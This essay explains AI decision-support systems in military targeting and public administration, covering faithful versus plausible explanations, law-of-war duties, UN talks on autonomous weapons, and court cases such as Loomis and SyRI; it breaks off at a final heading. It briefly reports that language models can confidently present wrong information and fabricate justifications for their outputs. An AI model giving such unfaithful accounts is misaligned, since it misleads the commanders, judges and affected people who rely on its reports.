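# Explaining AI decisions in military and government use, and the limits of putting a model's output into words

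## What does it mean to explain an AI decision?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a computer system produced a particular output. The research field that tries to supply such accounts is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) traces the label to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, asked for proposals for AI systems that people could understand and trust. Armed forces and public agencies now routinely act on AI outputs, and under law and military doctrine, someone should be able to say why.

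"AI decision" is a loose phrase, because most of the systems in question only analyse data and recommend or rank options. A person formally decides, and can follow the recommendation or ignore it. These systems are usually called decision-support systems. A report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the military kind as tools that supply analyses, recommendations and predictions to inform human decisions. Tajouri and colleagues point out that having a human sign off at the end does not make the consequences any smaller.

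### How a learned model gets from input to output

Decision-support systems have existed since the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, to which engineers gradually added more knowledge of the field. With patience, anyone could look up the rule behind a recommendation. Developers have since moved from writing rules to training models on data, so there is no longer a rule to look up.

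Tajouri and colleagues describe a lender's scoring formula that multiplies an applicant's income, credit history and number of recent defaults by −0.2, −0.3 and 0.5 respectively, then adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the lender refuses the loan. The multipliers are the model's weights. In a learned model, a training program sets the weights, so nobody decides how heavily a default should count. The program starts with arbitrary weights, computes scores for past borrowers whose later behaviour is on record, measures the error, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats.

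This model is interpretable because a person can still follow a calculation with three weights. A neural network does the same kind of multiplying and adding in many layers, with a simple extra step between them, and each layer's results become the next layer's inputs. It can take in an image as a grid of brightness values and output a label such as "tank" with a score. Large networks have billions of weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that people design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge, and that no human can easily decipher the resulting web of connections. A language model is a neural network that outputs a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reader of a briefing produced this way has no author to ask what a sentence was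 based on.

### Where the outputs go

Some military AI is used for perception. Wood and colleagues list models that pick out soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds, and others that process intercepted communications. The company Primer, for instance, markets a system that separates Russian speech from music and interference, translates it and summarises it in bullet points.

Some military systems go further and nominate targets. Israel's Lavender system combines phone and messaging metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags the highest scorers for possible lethal action. Outsiders know about it mainly through journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure. The best-known American system is the Maven Smart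 System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022 Maven let a team of 20 do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. It had 20,000 active users by 2025. Once a human approves, Maven also passes target information and fire orders to artillery units automatically.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate how an analyst might plan a strike with AI. Software combines intercepts, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. The analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the analyst learns that the target is about to move, they ask for options that use only the aircraft and weapons already in the area, and the revised plan involves a munition with a larger blast radius. A human authorises every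 step, but the system produces the ranking, the harm estimate and the strike options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure.

Civilian agencies receive the same kinds of output, such as a score for a judge deciding on bail, a map of "high-crime" areas for a police force, or a ranking that affects who receives a benefit or a university place. Military and civilian staff also use language models to draft text, which carries a particular risk because the model can draft the reasons for a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. *AI for Military Decision Making*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that these models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

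### Post-hoc, faithful, plausible and complete explanations

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The definition is deliberately broad, so an account can count as an explanation even if it is wrong or nobody can understand it. Qualifiers such as "accurate" and "understandable" are therefore needed to make useful distinctions between explanations.

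A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate step produces afterward. The step may be an algorithm that varies the input and records how the output changes, or a second model that writes a paragraph explaining the output. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, compare this to drawing a curve through a single point. Just as infinitely many curves pass through that point, infinitely many explanations fit a single decision, but only one matches the process that led to it. The person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is that one.

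A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) states this older distinction especially clearly and uses an invented case to show that an explanation can convince and help users without being faithful. In that case, a model processes a text, and an explainer adds a heat map that is supposed to show which words the output was based on. The map marks random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the maps that mark content words more convincing, so they trust the right outputs more often and do better at their task. But none of the maps is faithful, because none reflects how the model produced its output.

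The case is artificial, as Jacovi and Goldberg admit, but it shows why neither better results by users nor people's ratings can establish that an explanation is faithful. Anyone able to judge by eye whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. In court, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, read a sensible explanation and take it for the model's actual basis. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there. This seems right, because a judge given no explanation would at least know that something was missing.

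Language models make the problem more common. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) described their explanations of their own answers as plausible by default, and reported that there was no agreed measure of faithfulness. Measurement is still unsettled, and Sun (2026) devotes part of a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, to testing whether the existing measures are reliable. Sun also treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

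A complete explanation is a description from which someone could work out the model's output on every possible input. Sheh and Monteath note that one can always print out all of a network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output), but that for any serious problem the printout is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. A faithful explanation doesn't have to be complete and may cover only one output. However, any explanation short enough to read leaves information out, and Jacovi and Goldberg infer that for some inputs it must differ from what the model does. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, which is more practical to know when making a decision.

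### Cause, correctness and justification

Asking "why?" about a model's output combines three questions that need different evidence: what caused the output, whether it is correct, and whether acting on it is justified.

Suppose an image model labels a truck under camouflage netting as a missile launcher. A faithful explanation might be that the netting and the length of the vehicle led to the label, and that without the netting the label would have been "lorry". This explains why the model chose the label, but confirming whether there is a launcher under the net takes a second sensor or someone on the ground. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, and either can be present without the other. A faithful explanation can still help an analyst judge a label. If it showed that the label depended on a time stamp in the corner of the image, the analyst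 would have good reason to distrust the label. Even then the label could be correct, just as a label with a sensible-looking basis could be wrong.

Even if there really is a launcher, whether to strike it depends on who is in the house next door, what the orders and the law allow, and whether waiting an hour would do any harm. The image model received none of this as input, so even a faithful account of its calculation could not include it.

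The commander here needs grounds for action, meaning facts and reasons that the decision-maker can check and that would justify the decision if they are true. An intercepted order to fire from that location would be part of such grounds, as would a recent count of the people nearby. Neither is information about the model, so a commander could have sound grounds without any explanation of the label. Even a perfect explanation of the label could leave the commander with no grounds for a strike.

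Tajouri and colleagues make a related distinction for civilian decisions between explaining how a decision came about and justifying it by giving reasons to accept it. A lender can explain a refused loan by telling the applicant, "Your income is below the threshold." To justify the refusal, the lender has to defend the threshold, for example by showing that it protects borrowers from debts they cannot afford and that people just below it can have their applications reviewed again.

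French university admissions show that explaining an algorithm does not necessarily explain its decisions to the people affected. Since 2018, the national platform, Parcoursup, has matched students to places with the Gale-Shapley algorithm. People wrote this procedure rather than training it, so the matching step is not opaque in the way a neural network is. Rejected applicants still feel that nobody has told them why they were rejected. Tajouri and colleagues report that the available help focuses on the algorithm's design, while applicants want to know why a good student did not get in; a single department may receive between 500 and 1,000 appeals a year and answer them with standard letters. Some complaints do concern missing explanations, since departments set their own criteria and do not always disclose how they apply them. But a full account of the matching procedure would not address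 the other complaints.

Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing an algorithm's inner workings than on what they call algorithmic justifiability, the algorithm's capacity to give people an understanding of why its decision is correct. Tajouri and colleagues give an example that shows the difficulty of relying on justification alone. A company's software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the local economy, which is a respectable reason but may hide a wish to keep out poorer or minority candidates. Detecting this requires finding out what actually caused the rejections, so the cause of a decision still matters even when justification is the final aim.

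### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying for whom. One of their scenarios is a military operation to kill or capture someone a machine learning system helped find. Analysts operate the system, a mission commander gives the order, and a tribunal may later examine that order. The table adapts the paper's roles to military and government use.

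| Who asks | What they need to do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Operator, such as an intelligence analyst | Check that the system received the right data and the right question; decide what to pass on; answer the commander's queries |
| Commander or deciding official | Accept the output, reject it or wait for more evidence |
| Tester | Predict where the system will fail and set limits on its use before anyone relies on it |
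| Investigator | Reconstruct a past output, find out whether data, model or people were at fault, and prevent a repeat |
| Court or tribunal | Judge whether the decision met the legal standard |
| Affected person | Understand the decision, correct errors in it, change their own situation or mount a challenge |

One person may hold several of these roles. A judge who consults a bail score both operates the system and makes the bail decision, so the judge has to catch errors in the defendant's record as well as weigh the score.

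The same explanation will rarely serve every audience. Tomsett and colleagues doubt that a commander who does not operate the system gains much from information about its internals. A commander mostly lacks grounds for the decision. Testers and investigators have the greatest need for an explanation that accurately reflects how the system reached its decision. Sheh and Monteath describe an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Knowing which parts of the image led to the mistake helps, but the people in charge also want to know how training produced it, since that may indicate where else the same error will occur.

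For an affected person, the most practical explanation is often a counterfactual one, which states what change to the input would have changed the output. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that another 100 euros of monthly income would have been enough. That helps an applicant who wants to apply again but is less useful to one who thinks the refusal was wrong. Schmude et al. (2025) distinguish explainability, which serves understanding, from contestability, which lets people challenge and appeal decisions. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, add that challenging a decision requires its rationale as well as information about the system.

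These interests can also conflict. A lender may fear that applicants who understand the score will game it. In the kill-or-capture scenario, the person with the most at stake would use an explanation to avoid detection, so the military has strong reason to withhold it before the operation. Afterwards that person may be dead, and the tribunal has to request the explanation instead.

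## What reasons must a commander have before acting on an AI recommendation?

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, regulates attacks and what the person ordering one must find out and weigh beforehand. It does not require a commander to explain a computer's output. The main text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to it, but most states accept its basic rules on attacks as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

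### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

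Article 57 also requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The Protocol does not define "feasible". When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that it understood the word to mean whatever is practicable or practically possible at the time, considering both humanitarian and military circumstances.

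The proportionality rule in Article 51 forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander must compare deaths, injuries and damage with a military gain, and the treaty gives no common unit for the comparison.

Courts judge these decisions from the commander's position at the time. A committee that examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's place, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This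 test protects a commander who makes a reasonable mistake, but not one who ignored available information. A strike that goes well does not prove that anyone took the required precautions.

Commanders have long relied on instruments and informants they could not explain, and this standard does not forbid it. Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on what the commander knew about how often and in what conditions the source was wrong, and whether other evidence supported it.

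### A lorry with a score of 0.94

A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional-development site, includes a scene that shows how little time a commander may have to weigh a recommendation. At 02:47 a commander receives a strike recommendation from a coalition partner's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. One of the partner's intelligence cells, whose members the commander has never met, has tracked the target's pattern of life for sixteen hours. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. To apply the three rules to this scene, suppose the target is a lorry in a walled yard at the edge of a town, and the model has labelled it a rocket launcher.

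To apply the principle of distinction, the commander needs to know whether the lorry is a launcher. The meaning of the score depends on how the developers tested the model. If the score is well calibrated, about 94 of every 100 vehicles that received it in testing were launchers. That proportion does not carry over to a place where launchers are rarer. Suppose half the test vehicles were launchers, so the odds before anyone looked at an image were even. A score of 0.94 means odds of 94 to 6, so the image has multiplied the odds by about 16. In the town, perhaps one similar vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, which makes the starting odds 1 to 99. Multiplying by 16 gives 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%, although the screen still shows 0.94.

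Even that calculation assumes that lorries and launchers look the same in the town as they did in the test images. The sixteen hours of surveillance may raise the probability again, perhaps by a lot, but the law sets no percentage at which a target becomes lawful. The United Kingdom stated in 1998 that it understands the presumption of civilian status to apply only where substantial doubt remains after the information has been assessed. The commander must still decide what counts as substantial.

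The age of the evidence also matters. A purpose-built launcher is a military objective by nature and remains one, but an ordinary lorry that carried rockets yesterday was a military objective only through its use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. A model working from yesterday's images could correctly identify a vehicle as a military objective at that time, even though it is no longer one when the missile hits it.

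The duty of precaution means the commander should investigate these doubts. The commander could look at the image, ask when the sensor took it, and ask whether the surveillance team and the model relied on the same source. If the team started watching the lorry because the model had flagged it, and interpreted everything it saw with that in mind, its agreement with the model is weak confirmation. These questions concern provenance, the record of where each piece of input data came from, how old it is and who checked it. The Cove's article proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the score, the model's identifier and a provenance flag, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising anything. It also includes five draft questions for the legal officer, none of them about why the model produced its output. They cover whether verification independent of the AI shows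 that the target is lawful, whether the proportionality assessment holds, where the data came from, whether Australian rules of engagement allow the strike, and what the officer would ask with ten more seconds.

An explanation could still matter legally because commanders must take feasible precautions. If the software can faithfully show, within two seconds, which part of the image led to the label, looking at that display is a feasible precaution, and skipping it would be hard to defend. The ninety-second limit needs the same scrutiny. It is real if the launcher is about to fire, but if the launcher is parked and nobody loses anything by waiting, sending a drone for a second look is feasible too.

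The score has no bearing on proportionality. To assess that, the commander needs to know who is in the house beside the yard, what the chosen weapon does at that distance and what destroying this launcher tonight would achieve. A decision-support system may separately estimate civilian harm, but someone has to know which buildings the estimate covered and how recent the count of people was. The commander then has to judge whether the expected deaths are excessive, and defend that judgement.

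A confidence score alone cannot meet the standard. If the model's error rate in similar conditions is known, the score can be one of the grounds for action, much like a report from an informant with a known record. At 02:47, the commander has a score of 0.94 from a partner's model but no such error rate to hand, so the score is considerably weaker evidence than it appears.

### What a weapons reviewer has to predict

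Part of the work should happen long before a commander sees a recommendation. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer needs figures for accuracy, blast and fuse failure to assess a conventional bomb, but to assess a learned targeting system, the reviewer needs to predict which objects it will confuse, how often, and in what terrain and weather, when an enemy is trying to deceive it and its operators are short of time.

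None of that requires an explanation of each output. But a reviewer has results from a limited set of tests and must extrapolate to untested conditions, and an explanation can show where the extrapolation will fail. For example, it can show that a model relies on a time stamp, which means the model will do well on every test image with that stamp but may fail on images without it.

Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software needs an Article 36 review, since it fires nothing. A report adopted on 4 September 2026 by the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has complicated the question. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally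 integrated" instead. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that the old phrase excluded equipment such as a weather station, whose data a missile battery can use but does not need. The new phrase might cover sensors and analytical software merely because they could feed a targeting cycle, and those components might then need a review. The group's chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended the wider scope.

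Models also change after a review. The Cove's article suggests that Australia should publish a rule for reviewing decision-support systems again when their underlying model changes. The UN draft called for a new review of modifications with a substantial impact on targeting functions or effects. New Zealand objected that a state may need a review to find out whether the impact is substantial, according to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This objection is hard to answer for neural networks, because retraining can shift every weight slightly and engineers can't tell the effect by reading the new weights.

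### What current policies require

National and alliance policies add their own wording to the treaty rules. The Cove's article treats the 2023 US directive, the UK's November 2024 publication and NATO's 2024 revision as current. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes the relevant training provision of the non-binding, US-led Political Declaration on military AI.

| Policy | Status | What it requires |
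|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems | Reissued January 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"; interfaces that trained operators readily understand; technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain |
| US defence AI principles | Adopted 2020; the 2023 directive applies them to weapon systems | Under "traceable": personnel with an appropriate understanding of the technology, and auditable methods, data sources and documentation |
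| NATO principles of responsible use | Adopted October 2021; strategy revised July 2024 | Under "explainability and traceability": applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent |
| UK defence AI policy | Principles of 2022; Joint Service Publication 936, version 1.1, November 2024 | Relevant people who appropriately understand systems and their outputs; designs that make this possible |
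| Australian defence AI policy | March 2026 | Lawfulness, including Article 36 review; values-based principles; proportionate controls |
| Political Declaration | Launched 2023; nearly 60 endorsing states by October 2024 | Training so that users "sufficiently understand" capabilities and limitations; data sources and methods that defence personnel can audit |
| UN expert group's report | Adopted September 2026; talks continue to 2028 | Use and anticipated effects that people can understand; control and human judgement; legal reviews |

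The principles' names are a poor guide to what they require. The American principle called "traceable" is largely about understanding. NATO's principle has "explainability" in its title but requires applications to be understandable, and a simple interface and good training might achieve that without explaining any particular output. The US directive is the most explicit about explanation, but it applies to weapon systems and does not clearly cover separate software that only ranks targets.

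The most common demand is that users understand the system, nearly always with a qualifier such as "appropriate" or "sufficient". These qualifiers sensibly allow a logistics planner to know less than a targeting officer, but they don't specify how much the targeting officer needs to know. The Cove's article, which is one contributor's opinion and not official policy, finds no published Australian doctrine that sets a standard for a commander acting on an AI recommendation under this kind of time pressure. It adds that Australians in a coalition in practice work to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool.

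### The dispute over an explainability duty

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's draft on autonomous weapons as of 18 December 2025, required states to ensure that people understood a system's capabilities and limitations. It also called for understandable interfaces, but it no longer contained the words "explainable" or "traceable". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots pressed for both words to be restored, and the July 2026 draft again required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

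The Red Cross wanted states to keep all four requirements: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In its August paper, the ICRC argued that these requirements, together with a ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest defence in the September debate, arguing that a commander can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable, and that this judgement is useful only if the system reliably behaves that way. Afterwards, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish what happened and who should answer for it.

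Several governments resisted. According to United Nations transcripts, India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", because the law of war does not use these terms and nobody knew what they would mean for weapon design. Russia also wanted the words defined before it would accept them, and the United Arab Emirates pointed out that no agreed technical or legal definition existed. The United States argued, more fundamentally, that the law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system. France supported the four concepts but said that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning, and it proposed adding the word "adequately".

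The complaint about vagueness was fair, because the draft's own supporters used "traceability" in different senses. When Turkey argued that individual responsibility for an autonomous attack remains legally unsettled, the chair replied that this was why the draft contained terms such as traceability. According to the United Nations record, the British delegate said later that day that in technical use traceability generally means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, not tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. The UK therefore suggested keeping only "explainability", owed to those who make decisions about developing and using the system. Dropping traceability would lose something, because a log can record which image went in, which version of the model processed it and who approved the result, even when no one can explain the result.

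The argument that these are not law-of-war terms is weaker. Ireland and the Red Cross replied that the CCW's own protocol on mines contains technical specifications that the general law does not. The American argument is partly right, because Article 57 contains no separate duty to understand a weapon. But a commander who must anticipate a weapon's effects needs some understanding of it. The US delegation accepted this in its alternative wording, which would have had states test systems so that users could understand their capabilities, limitations and effects and comply with the rules on attack. It is still disputed whether knowing how reliably a system performs is enough.

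The group adopted its report by consensus about two days after these exchanges. Presenting it at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair described a requirement that "the use and anticipated effects" of the weapons can be understood, but his summary did not mention explainability or traceability. Austria complained that the final text had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. In November the treaty's member states gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument, so the talks have not yet produced any binding duty of explanation. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from states including the US and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty,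 and states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument will be binding.

### The double black box

Even if the armed forces required explanations internally, outsiders could still check little. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, calls this problem a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. Secrecy already hides much national security work from legislators, courts and the public. When that work relies on a machine-learning model, even the officials using it may not understand it, so they may be unable to give overseers a full account. Deeks worries that democracies will lose their means of checking whether such decisions are lawful, competent and supported by reasons. She has suggested borrowing from the American rules on covert action, under which the president must approve an operation and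 notify Congress.

Some of the secrecy has good reasons. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, notes that details of how a military system works could show an enemy how to poison its data or interfere with its operation. She distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military's own operators understand a system, from external transparency towards other states and the public, and finds that armed forces are much more willing to offer internal transparency. A defender of current practice could add that inspectors and legislators with security clearances already oversee technologies they could not build or repair, and that they can demand test results and logs without understanding a network's calculations.

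That reply is persuasive about the model but less so about the secrecy, because it depends on overseers knowing that a system exists and having the authority and technical staff to question it. Better explanation methods would not give them that knowledge, authority or staff, and declassifying a system would not make its outputs intelligible, so the two problems need separate remedies. Deeks's proposal mainly addresses secrecy, by making sure that someone outside the executive learns of the most dangerous uses.

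The secrecy can also keep the person giving the order from learning how the model was trained and tested. The Australian commander at 02:47 is using a model that another country supplied, and may have no right to see its training data or test results. Private suppliers also keep information confidential for commercial reasons. Before the UN report was adopted, Turkey said that nothing in it should require states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data, according to United Nations transcripts. A commander in that position can still ask the partner for the age of the images, the model's error rate in similar terrain and the evidence that did not come from the model. If the partner will not provide them, the commander can decline to authorise the strike.

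## What must a government tell a person about a decision made with AI?

Militaries do not give reasons to the people they target, but a civil agency that cuts someone's benefit or ends their employment usually has to say why, and the person can take those reasons to a tribunal or a court.

Reasons let people contest a decision, since nobody can correct an error they do not know about. In Gardner v. Florida (1977), a judge had sentenced a man to death based partly on a report that his lawyers never saw in full. The US Supreme Court overturned the sentence because the man had no opportunity "to deny or explain" the information.

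Reasons also let a court review what an agency did. An American court usually checks whether the material the agency had in front of it supports the reasons it gave at the time, rather than making the decision afresh. Judges reject "post hoc rationalizations", which are grounds that government lawyers think of afterwards and on which the agency never relied. A post-hoc explanation of a model's output is also produced afterwards, but it can still be faithful to how the model reached that output.

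### A risk score at sentencing

The best-known American case on the subject is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a person's criminal record and interview answers with data on other offenders. COMPAS rates the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision. He imposed a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

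The developer, Northpointe, regarded COMPAS as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighted the factors. Loomis argued that he could not verify a score without seeing how the software had calculated it. The court replied that he could check the inputs. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including the number of times police had arrested him (12), and he could correct them or argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

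Loomis could dispute whether there had been twelve arrests, but not whether they deserved the weight they were given. He also could not tell whether the people in the comparison group were similar to him. An expert witness testified that the sentencing court did not know whether that group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the scores, within limits. Judges may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Any report containing a score must warn the judge that the weights are secret, that nobody has validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that it needs regular updating.

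A judge who reads a warning of this kind knows to discount the score, but not by how much. The ban on treating the score as decisive is more useful, because the judge must then have other grounds, which the defendant can see and dispute. But the ban is hard to enforce. Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores, and there is no way to check whether that is true.

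### Formulas for benefits and jobs

Judges demanded more in a dispute over disability benefits. *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, concerned adults with developmental disabilities whose care is paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Each year the state capped its spending on each person. According to the court's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2012), an assessor recorded the person's needs by hand, then typed them into a form with fields such as feeding, toileting and nursing, and software calculated what Medicaid would pay towards each. The plaintiffs alleged in their complaint, published by Courthouse News, that the state had used a secret method to cut their budgets by as much as 42%.

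The state's notices only listed factors that might have affected a budget. In a ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), Judge B. Lynn Winmill found that the notices violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because they never explained which combination of factors had affected each person's budget. By 2015, a federal appeals court had upheld his view of the notices, according to a later account by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho.

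The formula itself was bad, so better notices would not have been enough. Richard Eppink, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said in 2017 that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors, then derived the formula from the rest. An explanation of one person's budget could have described this calculation correctly without revealing the flaw. The defect came to light because the lawsuit brought out the method and data behind the formula. In 2016 Winmill ruled that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered substantial new safeguards, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represented the plaintiffs. A settlement that year required the state to build a new system, but according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*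 page, Idaho has yet to introduce a fair one, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the process.

Houston's school district used scores from SAS software to help decide which teachers' contracts to end. The software compared the test results of a teacher's pupils with the results it predicted for them, but SAS kept its method secret. In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), a federal court in Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure that their scores were right, and it refused to dismiss their due process claim. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its method, because he reasoned that if a public body wants to make high-stakes employment decisions with a secret algorithm that cannot satisfy due process, the remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the algorithm secret. The case settled before trial, and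 the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

The Houston case also showed that one person's score can depend on everyone else's. The district had told teachers that it could not correct a mistake in one score without running the whole analysis again, which might change other teachers' scores. Even a teacher who knew the formula and all of their own data could not have reproduced their score.

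### The Dutch fraud-detection system

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law allowed SyRI to combine up to 17 categories of government data, including records on work, housing, debts and benefits. Its risk model then flagged people for investigation, and the state had no duty to tell them they had been flagged.

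The government kept both the model and its risk indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to escape detection. This is a better reason than commercial advantage, because a published list of fraud indicators would help fraudsters. But the state did not give the court objective, verifiable information about the model either. The claimants, a group of civil rights organisations and individuals, suspected that SyRI used deep learning, which the state denied. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague said it could not tell who was right.

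The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that a flag was not itself a penalty. But it held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government did not appeal. Unlike in Loomis, where the defendant bore the consequences of not being able to examine the method, the Dutch state bore them because it could not justify its interference with private life while withholding the evidence.

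### A ten-euro phone contract

The most detailed ruling on what an explanation must contain came from a dispute over a private credit score. It matters to governments because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the same right to an explanation from most public bodies.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court had strong signs that this explanation was unfaithful, in the sense used earlier.

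The EU court ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation. Software can often find such changes without anyone understanding the model, and the next section describes how.

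The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be faithful and readable, but not complete. A counterfactual could meet this standard without justifying the refusal, for example by showing that CK would have passed at a different address.

It is harder to see how CK could know that the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With those she could have checked the company's account against other cases. But the list would contain other people's data, and Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company in this position must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also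 ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The authority or court can therefore check the explanation, though the person who asked for it often cannot.

CK won a final decision in Austria in October 2019, but the EU court did not answer questions about enforcing it until more than five years later.

### Refusing to explain and being unable to

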